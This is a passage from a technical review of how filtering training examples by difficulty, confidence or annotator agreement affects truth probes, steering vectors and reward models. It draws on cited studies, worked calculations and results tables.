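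A filter can also fail by removing every negative example, as it did with the last of the 12 datasets. That dataset labels cities by whether they have more than 30,000 inhabitants, and larger cities were treated as easier. All the cities in the easiest quarter had more than 30,000 inhabitants, so the researchers had to leave the dataset out.

The results also complicate the earlier theory, in which filtering on features shifts the difference in means but not logistic regression. In these experiments, the difference in means fell from 76% to 69% when training used only easy questions, while logistic regression on the same activations fell from 81% to 68%. The theory's prediction for logistic regression requires plenty of data, and these probes had at most 4,000 training examples, fewer than the number of dimensions in the larger models' activations. On contrast pairs, the two methods lost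 about the same amount.

Two methods that search for a truth direction without labels did better when fitted only to Alice's easy questions than when fitted to all questions. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% with the easy questions and 15% with all of them, while a method based on principal components recovered 54% and 36%. The full set apparently included Bob's prompts too, so difficulty may not explain the whole improvement.

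### What models find hard

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer when they ranked questions by what models get wrong. They collected the answers of thousands of models to six sets of questions and applied item response theory, which test designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. In the version they used, a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

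$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - \beta).$$

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 3.

The researchers divided each dataset into ten bins from easiest to hardest, fine-tuned seven models on one bin at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on neighbouring bins and less as the gap in difficulty grew, sometimes leaving the model less accurate than before. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, Qwen2.5-14B improved on easy questions after training on the easiest bin, but the improvement shrank quickly in the harder half. On ARC, training on any bin made almost no difference.

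Kordi and colleagues think that earlier studies overestimated transfer because people and models find different questions hard. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation with model difficulty of 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, another set of mathematics problems. A training set that looks easy to people may therefore contain many questions that are hard for models. But Hase and colleagues also found high recovery when they used smaller models to measure difficulty, so this mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

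Hase and colleagues found only low correlations among their seven measures of difficulty, which is a problem for anyone who wants to filter by difficulty. A judge model may not help much. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), language models estimated the difficulty of items from a large reading and writing test. Their best agreement with the measured levels was 0.578, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. All the models struggled to identify hard items, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. A strong judge may therefore leave in examples that are hard for the weaker model being studied.

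The results of Kordi and colleagues are less worrying for probes than they first appear. Fine-tuning changes the whole model and can damage skills it already had, while fitting a probe leaves the model unchanged. A filter also usually keeps much more than the easiest tenth of the data. The researchers could not test a model on the bin it had trained on, so their results don't show how much a model could have improved on the hardest questions. Some of those questions may seem hard because their answer keys are wrong, which makes good models appear to fail.

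Tests on probes give mixed results. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes trained on simple statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or" on three topics. Poulis and colleagues found that probes start to do worse on counting tasks when the lists reach three cities, even if they were trained on those tasks.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a much larger difference between training and test data. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger and used it to detect malicious sequences of computer commands. With Llama 3.1 70B, its AUROC was 0.87, which is high for a probe trained only on number comparisons. With the 8B model, it was only 0.67, while a method trained on a balanced set of commands reached 0.75.

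The same kind of probe did worse when the test data contained a distracting feature. Canavan and colleagues tested the probe on whether political statements were factually correct, and its predictions matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The probe was trained on number comparisons, which have no political leaning, so it could not have learned from them to ignore that feature.

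### When easy examples are the better choice

Easy examples can be better than hard ones even if their labels are equally reliable. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) studies a simple classifier trained on random points, labelled by which side of a true boundary they fall on. Points far from the boundary are easy and points near it are hard. When the initial dataset is small relative to the number of dimensions, it is better to keep the easy examples, because they show roughly where the boundary lies. When it is large, it is better to keep the hard ones, which locate the boundary more precisely. The paper reports the same switch for an image classifier.

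A calculation for the difference in means shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose a team has 2,000 examples with one relevant feature, $t$, and 1,000 irrelevant ones, all independent and standard normal, and an example is harmful exactly when $t > 0$. In a finite sample, the class averages also differ slightly on the irrelevant features, which turns the learned direction away from $t$. If $n$ is the number of examples kept and $m$ is their average distance from the boundary, the angle $\phi$ between the learned direction and $t$ is approximately given by

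$$\tan\phi = \frac{\sqrt{1000/n}}{m}.$$

| Examples kept | $n$ | $m$ | Angle from $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 0.80 | 42° |
| Easiest, with $\lvert t\rvert > 1$ | 635 | 1.53 | 39° |
| Random | 635 | 0.80 | 58° |
| Hardest | 635 | 0.20 | 81° |

Dropping 68% of the data slightly improves the direction because the remaining examples lie much further from the boundary. In this setting, keeping only the hardest examples gives a worse difference in means than keeping everything, with any amount of data. The switch to hard examples applies to methods that rely more on points near the boundary.

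Most probes have few training examples relative to their number of dimensions. Hase and colleagues used 160 examples, with 16,384 dimensions in each activation. The shortage is probably less severe than it looks, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The theory still gives teams a good reason to prefer easy examples.

That reason depends on how the team decides which examples are easy. In the calculation, an example is easy because it lies far from the true boundary. A judge's confidence may also depend on a misleading cue, which would tilt the direction as in the earlier worked example. Very strict filters may also fail for other reasons. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that ranking examples by a score and keeping only the top-ranked ones generally works badly when a team keeps 30% of its data or less.

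### When harder examples were more useful

A direct test of a confidence filter gave the opposite result. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded the probability a model gave to each example's correct label after every pass through the training data. They called the average of these probabilities the model's confidence, and their standard deviation its variability. They then retrained RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on different thirds of WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles about what a sentence refers to.

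| Training examples | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on a separate set of similar puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| A random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| The third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| The third with the highest variability | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the confident examples gave scores 3.9 points lower on WinoGrande and 1.7 points lower on the other puzzles than training on a random selection of the same size. Training on the most variable examples, which Swayamdipta and colleagues call ambiguous, gave higher scores on the other puzzles than training on the full dataset. *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (2022) also reports excellent results on new kinds of data after training mostly on ambiguous examples.

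Easy examples were still necessary. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model only on the most variable 17% of the data, it did no better than chance, but replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones brought it above chance. Examples with consistently low confidence were often bad data. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect wrong labels from low confidence and checked 50 of the WinoGrande examples it flagged. They judged 67% of these to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of those it had not flagged.

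In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), Sanh, Wolf and colleagues studied what a model can learn from examples that a weaker model gets wrong. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A small model had learned shortcuts, treating words such as "not" as a sign of contradiction and many shared words as a sign that the second sentence follows. The researchers then did roughly the reverse of confidence filtering by training a larger model, BERT-base, with little weight on examples the small model confidently got right and more weight on its confident mistakes.

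The larger model's accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on pairs where shared words are misleading, but fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on pairs where relying on shared words works, and from 84.5% to 81.4% on an ordinary test. The method needs some examples that contradict the shortcut. When Sanh and colleagues added an artificial clue that almost always indicated the correct answer, too few such examples remained and the benefit disappeared.

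Both 2020 studies fine-tuned whole models that had learned much less in pretraining than current ones. A newer model may already represent the property that the older models had to learn from difficult examples, so a probe would only have to find it. Even then, a probe trained only on examples where a shortcut works can learn the shortcut instead. Jayabahu's probes did this when they followed the model's answer rather than the secret bit.

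### Hard questions and borderline cases

The filter may remove both a hard sum and the request to scan a company's network, because a judge may be unsure about both. The sum still has a definite answer, which the model may have computed even if the judge has not. Nobody can label the request definitively without learning its purpose, and people disagree about some other borderline cases even when they know all the facts.

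The main experiments on easy training data cover only questions with definite answers. Hase and colleagues count expert disagreement as a sign of hardness only if the experts agree that an objective solution exists. They also warn that their results may not extend to questions that nobody can label reliably. Mallen and colleagues expect truth to match human judgment "in confident cases", which leaves open what a truth probe should do in less confident cases.

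A model can have low confidence on an example because it is difficult or because it is borderline. Swayamdipta and colleagues checked this on the development set of SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Five people had labelled each pair in that set, and they often disagreed about the pairs on which the model had low confidence. The paper's "hard-to-learn" examples therefore probably include borderline cases as well as difficult ones and labelling mistakes. The development set had already been filtered to leave out pairs without a majority label.

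In one test, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no agreed answer. A good truth probe should give correct solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores and the political claims scores in between. Several methods separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. But for every method trained on easy examples or without labels, the mathematics problems accounted for less than 60% of the variance in scores. If both groups of scores have the same average, a share of 60% means that the political scores spread about 82% as widely as the mathematical ones, so these methods were almost as confident about the political claims as about the solutions.

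This result doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, and the mixture is unrealistic enough that some methods simply told the two sources apart. But it does show that good performance on hard questions doesn't guarantee sensible scores on contested ones. A probe trained only on clear statements has no examples where a middling score is correct, so nothing in its training penalises extreme scores on contested claims.

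Some of the case for training on easy data does apply to borderline requests. The argument about cost is stronger for them, because their labels are probably noisier and more expensive than those of hard questions. A direction learned from clear requests may also rank borderline ones sensibly if the model represents harm as a matter of degree and the filter has not favoured a misleading cue. The network request might then score above a request for a recipe and below an order to deploy a worm. But the case for easy data also assumes that the model already has the right answer and the probe only has to read it, and that assumption doesn't carry over to borderline requests. Even with a good ranking, the team would still have to choose a threshold for the requests in the middle.

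## Steering vectors built from selected examples

A steering vector depends on which examples go into its two averages, even though it has no threshold to get wrong. Developers often produce these examples by instructing a model to show a trait or its opposite and recording the activations of its replies. Models don't always follow the instruction, and a cold reply to "be empathetic" would still count towards the empathetic average. It therefore makes sense to have a judge rate the replies and drop those that don't show the requested behavior.

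*Neural Transparency* (2025) uses such a filter, keeping replies to the positive instruction rated above 50 and replies to the negative one rated below 50. Other filters are stricter. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which maps character traits, keeps a trait only if at least ten pairs of prompts have ratings 50 or more points apart on a 100-point scale. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) builds a vector for unsafe replies from only the safest and most unsafe of four severity levels in a public dataset, so the two middle levels don't affect the vector.

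A strict filter could make a steering vector change behaviour more while making it represent the intended concept less accurately, so strength and meaning need separate tests. In the worked example, a judge scores requests by harmful purpose plus alarming vocabulary. If steering changes these two features in proportion to the vector, one unit of the unfiltered vector raises harmful purpose, and the judge's score, by 1. Keeping only the requests that the judge labelled correctly turns the vector 22.5° towards vocabulary. One unit then raises purpose by 0.92 and vocabulary by 0.38, so the judge's score rises by 1.31 and the vector appears 31% stronger. With the strictest filter in that example, the score would rise by 1.41 but purpose by only 0.71.

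### Top-ranked, bottom-ranked and random examples

*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) compares selected and random examples for building a vector that controls refusal. Each example pairs a request with a written reply, and the vector is the difference in means between refusals and helpful replies. The researchers ranked the examples and built one vector from the top 128 refusals and top 128 helpful replies, and another from the bottom 128 of each. They also built ten vectors from random selections of the same size.

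The ranking estimates whether the model saw an example during fine-tuning. Most of the scores depend on the probability the model assigns to the written reply. The "gap" score, for instance, compares the probability of each word with that of the model's most likely word at that point, so a reply scores highest if the model would have written it. Min-K%++ uses the least likely fifth of the words. The "twin" score compares the model with a copy trained without the safety data.

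Tülu-3-8B's public fine-tuning data include three of the seven datasets in the experiment. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not known to have trained on any of them, served as a control. The researchers subtracted each vector on harmful requests to make the model comply and added it on harmless requests to make the model refuse. Steerability is the share of requests on which at least one steering strength produced the intended change without garbling the text, averaged over the two kinds of request. Standard errors for the selected vectors range from 0.007 to 0.019.

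| Examples | Steerability, Tülu | Steerability, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Top by gap | 0.979 | 0.885 |
| Bottom by gap | 0.973 | 0.937 |
| Top by Min-K%++ | 0.974 | 0.489 |
| Bottom by Min-K%++ | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| Top by average rank | 0.979 | 0.837 |
| Bottom by average rank | 0.959 | 0.933 |
| Top by twin | 0.974 | no twin available |
| Bottom by twin | 0.954 | no twin available |
| Random, mean of ten (range) | 0.966 (0.949 to 0.981) | 0.943 (0.929 to 0.965) |

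On Tülu, vectors built from the top-ranked examples scored 0.009 to 0.014 higher than vectors built from random ones. The gap score had the largest advantage, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.001 to 0.029, so even this result is compatible with no gain. All four top-ranked vectors scored within the range of the random ones, though scores were so close to 1 that there was little room for improvement. On Llama, the vectors built from top-ranked examples scored 0.058 to 0.454 lower than the random ones.

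This ranking only partly substitutes for a confidence filter. It mostly measures the model's confidence in the wording of a reply, rather than anyone's confidence that the request is harmful. A stock refusal may score highly whatever the request. For example, one refusal in the data answers a user who wants to know a swear word with a letter missing.

Bodin and colleagues had also removed many unclear examples before ranking. They dropped replies that neither clearly refused nor clearly helped, and in two datasets they kept a request only if its harm label matched the reply. Even the random selections from those two datasets therefore include no harmful requests that were answered and no harmless requests that were refused.

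### How selection turns the vector

Bodin and colleagues also measured how ranking examples by score changes the steering vector's direction. Within each dataset, they built vectors from the top third, the bottom third and random thirds. A random third typically gave a vector about 7° from that of the whole dataset. The top and bottom thirds gave vectors 11° to 28° away on Tülu and 15° to 32° away on Llama, depending on the score used. They call this selection bias, because an example's score correlates with its position along the refusal direction, and the correlation differs between refusals and helpful replies.

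The top Min-K%++ selection on Llama gave the worst result in the table because its helpful replies and refusals came from different mixes of datasets. It took 74 of its 128 helpful replies but only 29 of its refusals from WildJailbreak, and 5 helpful replies and 41 refusals from CoCoNot. The resulting vector partly contrasts one dataset with another, and it lies about 50° from the vector for the whole pool. On 41% of requests, increasing the vector's strength garbled the text before producing the intended effect.

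The rotation alone can't explain this failure, because on Tülu some selected vectors were up to 36° from the full pool's vector and still steered as well as vectors built from randomly chosen examples. That helps anyone who only wants to change refusals, but it also means a steerability score may not reveal that a vector's meaning has shifted.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this point more generally. For five traits in two models, they compared the difference in means with the direction along which activations varied most. The two directions were often close to perpendicular, and in one case largely opposite, yet classifiers found little difference between the steered texts. Their explanation is that many directions hardly affect a model's output, so adding one of them to a vector changes its direction but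 not its effect. Some of the similarity may also have arisen because neither vector did much at the strengths tested.

### Separation and steering success

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no clear evidence that a wider gap between positive and negative examples makes a better vector, which is the assumption behind preferring strongly contrasting pairs. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from double spacing to manipulation, the correlation between the gap and the average trait score that a judge gave the steered replies was −0.045 (p = 0.756). With 50 behaviours, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong benefit but not a weak one. Using more examples improved steering even though it made the gap smaller.

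Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that the geometry of the examples does predict success. This study used 36 sets of questions with two possible answers and an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat. One of its predictors is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference of each pair. The other is the discriminability index,

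$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}},$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average positions of the positive and negative examples along the steering vector, and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are their variances. Behaviours with higher values on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

One of the two studies measures separation with $d'$, which divides the gap between the class averages by the standard deviation within each class, while Bas and Novak use the raw gap. If the averages are 4 units apart, the raw gap is 4 regardless of spread, but $d'$ is 4 when each class has a standard deviation of 1 and only 1 when the standard deviation is 4. Bas and Novak describe their gap once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores, but neither version accounts for the spread.

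This can't be the whole explanation, because in Braun's data the more steerable behaviours also had larger raw differences. The studies also used different measures of success. Braun measured how far the model's preference between two fixed answers shifted as the steering strength increased. Bas and Novak measured the level of a trait in free text, which may be high even without steering. Their steered text scored 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for text from prompted models, and this incoherence could have hidden a modest effect. So the results don't directly contradict each other, but Braun's predictors may not rank behaviours correctly in free text.

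Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, found that $d'$ can help choose the layer at which to steer, a narrower use that carries over to free text. They tested this on five behaviours in three models. When they averaged activations over the whole reply, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ gave a median of 89% of the improvement available at the best layer. This compares layers for one behaviour at a time, so it is compatible with the finding that separation is a poor guide to which behaviours steer well. They also found that, for well-separated behaviours in multiple-choice questions, a single output's position along the vector showed whether steering had worked, but it did not do so reliably in free text.

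None of these three studies tested whether filtering examples to increase their separation improves a vector, and $d'$ would be a poor measure of that. The earlier filter, which keeps only requests with $|t| > 1$, raises $d'$ from 2.6 to 6.8 but only lengthens the vector, which has the same effect as raising the strength $\alpha$. Bodin and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling their vectors to equal length. Before scaling, the lengths on Tülu ranged from 2.8 to 5.9.

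### Selecting on the outcome

A filter can also make a method look better than it is by selecting for the quality that the evaluation later measures. Hiramatsu and colleagues ran a control that shows how much this can matter. Their method splits a difference-in-means vector into more specific directions using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that here learns 16 directions and reconstructs each activation difference from a few of them. A language model describes what steering along each direction does, and a judge then rates from 0 to 2 how well steered replies to other instructions match the description. A direction passes the filter only if its average rating is above 1 and it is relevant to the dataset and distinct from the other directions.

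The evaluation measures whether a direction adds the same concept to replies regardless of the instruction. The directions that passed the filter scored higher on average than the original vector in seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. But the filter had already selected for consistency, because a direction is very unlikely to match one description across many instructions unless its effect is consistent.

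For the control, the researchers replaced the 16 learned directions with 16 randomly chosen activation differences and applied the same filter. At least one random candidate passed in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those seven, those that passed beat the original vector. The autoencoder's directions still beat the random ones that passed in six of the seven settings, and 36 of them passed in total, compared with 13 random ones.

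The improvement was real, since the survivors were still more consistent when Hiramatsu and colleagues used new instructions for the final evaluation. But without the control, a reader would have credited the autoencoder with an improvement that came partly from the filter.

Selecting examples can create a more harmful version of the problem. Suppose a judge gives high empathy ratings to effusive language, and a team uses it both to choose the examples and to rate the steered replies. A vector for effusiveness would then look like an excellent empathy vector. New test questions wouldn't expose the error, because the judge has the same bias on all of them. A judge with different biases might expose it, as might test replies that are effusive but not empathetic.

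### The same trait in different contexts

A vector may also depend on the role the model was playing when it produced the examples. Developers usually extract vectors from a model in its default role as an assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed materially when researchers prompted the model to adopt other personas and extracted the vector again. These changes went along with differences in steering and in how well probes worked.

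Filtering could further narrow the range of contexts in the examples. If a model shows strong empathy mainly when users describe a bereavement or a divorce, a filter for high ratings will keep mostly those conversations, and the vector may represent sadness or intimacy as well as empathy. It might then work poorly in a conversation about a delayed parcel, where mild empathy would be appropriate.

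Some vectors work better across contexts. Using Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* identifies a vector for which tasks a model prefers that continued to track those preferences as they shifted across prompts and situations. Braun found that seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors with distinct directions but similar overall performance. By Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument, similar performance doesn't show that the seven vectors have the same meaning.

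None of these studies builds the same vector with and without middling examples and compares the two versions on mild and mixed cases. Anthropic's *persona vectors* comes closest, with an experiment that uses system prompts encouraging a trait to varying degrees and measures how strongly each prompt activates the vector. This tests the vector on milder cases but doesn't show whether choosing different examples would have worked better.

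The severity labels that Hiramatsu and colleagues used already provide the data for the missing experiment, which would compare a vector built from the two extreme levels with one built from all four, counting every level above zero as unsafe. Both vectors should have the same length and come from the same number of examples, and a judge that played no part in selecting the examples should rate the results. Subtracting a good "unsafe" vector should make mildly dangerous advice safer without weakening a blunt warning about the same danger. If only the vector built from extremes also weakens the warning, the filter has changed what the vector represents.

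## Reward models trained on clear preferences

The doubtful examples for a reward model are comparisons in which annotators call a tie, split their votes or barely prefer one answer. Developers remove many of these. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it trained its reward model on all its preference data except pairs with similar responses. The original release of HelpSteer2, a public dataset of comparisons from NVIDIA, leaves out pairs with high disagreement, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Diverging Preferences*. For *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026), a reward model built from probes, the researchers pooled 117,492 comparisons and removed ties, conflicting duplicates and faulty entries, which reduced the set by 18% to 96,855.

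*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, describes a pipeline that has three annotators label each pair and discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. If every annotator has to choose an answer, a split vote is two to one, or 67% agreement, so this rule keeps only unanimous pairs.

Other filters rely on a model's scores. They keep a pair only if a judge or an existing reward model scores the two answers far apart, or if a model trained on similar data has a low loss on the pair. The gap between the two answers' scores is often called the margin, and filtering by margin can remove a lot of data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that about half the pairs in two popular datasets have ratings less than one point apart.

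Test sets often go through similar filters. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked research reports and discussed inconsistencies. If the annotators still disagreed, the researchers discarded the item, since each report might have its own advantages. The researchers also excluded pairs whose scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100. The remaining comparisons are close, but experts agree on the winner. A reward model that does well on them can make fine distinctions, but might still be overconfident when experts disagree.

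### How filters stretch the score gap

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60–40 split in favour of answer A calls for a score gap of 0.41, and a 90–10 split for one of 2.20. A model can learn these gaps from a single vote per pair if the data contain many similar pairs, because 40% of the votes on the 60–40 pairs will go to the less popular answer. Collecting more votes and then reducing them to one label removes some of this information:

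| Labels used for training | Gap if 60% prefer A | Gap if 90% prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair, or every vote | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| Majority of three votes | 0.61 | 3.55 |
| Three votes, unanimous pairs only | 1.22 | 6.59 |
| Majority of a very large group | No upper limit | No upper limit |

The majority of three votes favours A on 65% of the 60–40 pairs, which raises the reward gap from 0.41 to 0.61. With a very large group, the majority favours A on almost every such pair, so the model cannot tell a narrow preference from a universal one. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, likewise warns that hard labels on borderline samples create "artificial quality gaps".

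Requiring unanimity stretches the gaps in a regular way. If a share $p$ of people prefer A, three annotators all choose A with probability $p^3$ and all choose B with probability $(1-p)^3$. Among unanimous pairs, the gap is therefore

$$\log\frac{p^3}{(1-p)^3} = 3\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The filter triples every gap between two answers' scores. It keeps 28% of the 60–40 pairs and 73% of the 90–10 pairs, but a reward model that can represent the true gaps will still rank answers correctly if it has enough data, and only the scale of its scores will be wrong. When developers train a language model to raise these scores, they usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Tripling the scores has the same effect as cutting that penalty to a third, so a developer could reverse the effect by tuning the penalty.

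*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that such stretching can be useful. Random label errors shrink a reward model's weights towards zero, and selecting pairs with large margins scales them back up. As with a probe's probability scale, the stretching corrects the weights only if the minority votes are mistakes.

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) examines how very large gaps can also make a model fragile. Suppose a model estimates that 99% of people prefer A to B and 99% prefer C to B. Both gaps are 4.60, so the model predicts that 50% of people prefer A to C. If the first estimate rises by 0.9 percentage points to 99.9%, its gap becomes 6.91, and the predicted share who prefer A to C rises to 91%.

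### When correctness and style conflict

A filter does more damage if it removes every pair in which one answer is better on one quality and the other answer is better on a second. Suppose an answer earns 2 points for being correct and 1 for being polished, and people choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Comparison | True gap | Share preferring the first answer |
|---|---|---|
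| Correct and polished against wrong and plain | 3 | 95% |
| Correct against wrong, in the same style | 2 | 88% |
| Polished against plain, equally correct | 1 | 73% |
| Correct and plain against wrong and polished | 1 | 73% |

A filter that requires a gap of at least 2.5 keeps only the pairs in which one answer is correct and polished and the other is wrong and plain. These pairs determine that the weights on correctness and polish add up to 3, but not what each weight is. Weights of 2 and 1 fit perfectly, and so do 3 and 0, or 0 and 3. A model that gave correctness a weight of 0 and polish a weight of 3 would predict that 95% of people prefer a wrong, polished answer to a correct, plain one.

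A penalty on large weights splits the 3 points between correctness and polish according to how strongly the model's activations represent each, which need not match how much people value them. If the activations represent both equally strongly, each gets 1.5 points, and the last comparison in the table becomes a tie. If they represent polish twice as strongly, the smallest weights that fit the data make correctness worth 0.6 points and polish 2.4. The model then predicts that 86% of people prefer the wrong answer in that comparison, when 73% actually prefer the correct one.

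The unanimity rule avoids this problem. Three annotators happen to agree on 41% of the conflicting pairs, so the rule keeps some of them, and with enough data the model learns weights of 6 and 3. Both weights are three times too large, but correctness still counts twice as much as polish. A strict margin cut-off is more dangerous because it removes every conflicting pair, as the agreement filter did in the earlier example with harmful purpose and alarming vocabulary.

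### How often annotators disagree, and why

Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked at individual annotators' votes in two datasets drawn mostly from real users' requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs. They counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different answers, unless all of them saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

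The researchers then read samples of contested pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have several causes. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators disagreed over whether a 356-word or a 53-word reply was better. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% of disagreements, and requests with more than one valid reading to 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%.

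In 20% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed about which answer was better, both answers were refusals. Such pairs can teach a reward model how to decline a sensitive request, so keeping only the pairs annotators agreed on would remove useful safety examples along with disagreements over length.

The researchers trained reward models on each dataset, using either the majority label or each annotator's label as a separate example. The table shows the models' average predicted probability that the answer they scored higher would win in MultiPref.

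| Test pairs | Number of pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 127 | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 141 | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Contested | 178 | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 74 | 0.820 | 0.690 |

With majority labels, the reward model was slightly more confident about contested pairs (a probability of 0.798) than about agreed ones (0.786). These probabilities correspond to score gaps of 1.37 and 1.30. In HelpSteer2, confidence was slightly lower for contested pairs (0.722) than for agreed ones (0.751).

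Training on every label made the model less confident about all kinds of pairs, as expected from the arithmetic, but it still didn't distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. Using small score gaps to identify contested pairs gave an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49 for every single-score model the researchers tried, including two strong public ones. Models that predict a distribution of ratings reached up to 0.65, so the text contains some sign of controversy.

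None of these experiments compares keeping contested pairs with dropping them. The results do weaken one argument against dropping them, because an ordinary reward model trained on every vote still couldn't identify contested pairs. Removing those pairs might therefore not reduce that ability much. The conflict between correctness and style is a separate problem, outside the scope of these experiments.

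### Questions with more than one good answer

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's scores match a whole population's preferences. They had three annotators estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs of answers from six datasets. The reward model was DeBERTa-V3, a popular public model much smaller than current ones.

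Its predictions correlated with the annotators' average estimates at 0.802 on prompts with one correct answer and 0.572 on prompts with several. On two datasets it wasn't trained on, the correlations were 0.694 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.251 for prompts with several, but only ten of those pairs had a single correct answer, so that difference could be due to chance.

The model does seem weaker on prompts with several correct answers. Its predictions were off by 0.26 on average for these prompts and by 0.16 for the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lower correlation alone would not show this weakness, because a correlation can also fall when the true values vary less. If most subjective pairs split close to 50–50, even small errors would scramble their order. The weakness did not extend to pairs of near-paraphrases, where the correlation was about the same as for other pairs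 and the average error was smaller.

The estimates came from three people guessing what others would prefer, which is a weak substitute for a survey. The experiment shows that a reward model trained on one choice per pair can predict preferences poorly on subjective questions. It didn't vary how the training pairs were chosen, so it doesn't show that filtering makes those predictions worse.

### Evidence for dropping ambiguous pairs

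*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) compared filtered and unfiltered data. The researchers tracked the loss on each preference pair over several passes through the data. "Robust" pairs had a low loss, "non-robust" pairs had a high loss and low accuracy, and "ambiguous" pairs had a fluctuating loss and nearly random predictions. People also found it hard to tell apart the two responses in many of the ambiguous pairs.

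The researchers trained one reward model on each kind of pair, each on a subset half the size of the dataset, and another on the full dataset. They then trained a language model against each reward model and had GPT-4 compare its replies with reference answers. The percentages below exclude ties.

| Pairs used for the reward model | Helpfulness: wins and losses | Harmlessness: wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
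| Robust | 40.7% and 21.6% | 64.3% and 17.7% |
| Full dataset | 32.0% and 25.0% | 40.3% and 20.7% |
| Non-robust | 20.3% and 30.0% | 34.0% and 20.0% |
| Ambiguous | 25.3% and 47.4% | 23.3% and 18.0% |

Training on the robust half produced better results than training on twice as much unfiltered data. Swayamdipta and colleagues had found variable examples more useful than confident ones, but they used commonsense puzzles with definite answers, which can have reliable labels even when the model wavers. A close comparison between two chat replies may have no reliable label.

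The test prompts came from the same general collection as the training data, and the comparison doesn't include separate results for requests that people disagree about. Training on the robust pairs could therefore have improved the average result while making the model worse, or no better, on those requests.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues treat ambiguous pairs as noise and cite estimates that 20% to 40% of the pairs in public datasets may be corrupted. In the two datasets that Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied, most of the disagreement had causes other than errors in the answers, which suggests that much of the ambiguity isn't noise. Such errors contributed to 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other, or about 6% of all pairs in each. This 6% isn't an estimate of all bad labels, because unanimous annotators can also be wrong.

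A reward model that selects its own training data by loss tends to keep the pairs that agree with its current mistakes. In the paper's test with 40% of the labels flipped, this approach had the lowest accuracy of the variants tested. The paper proposes training two reward models that choose data for each other. This helps if the models make different mistakes, but both could still discard the same minority view.

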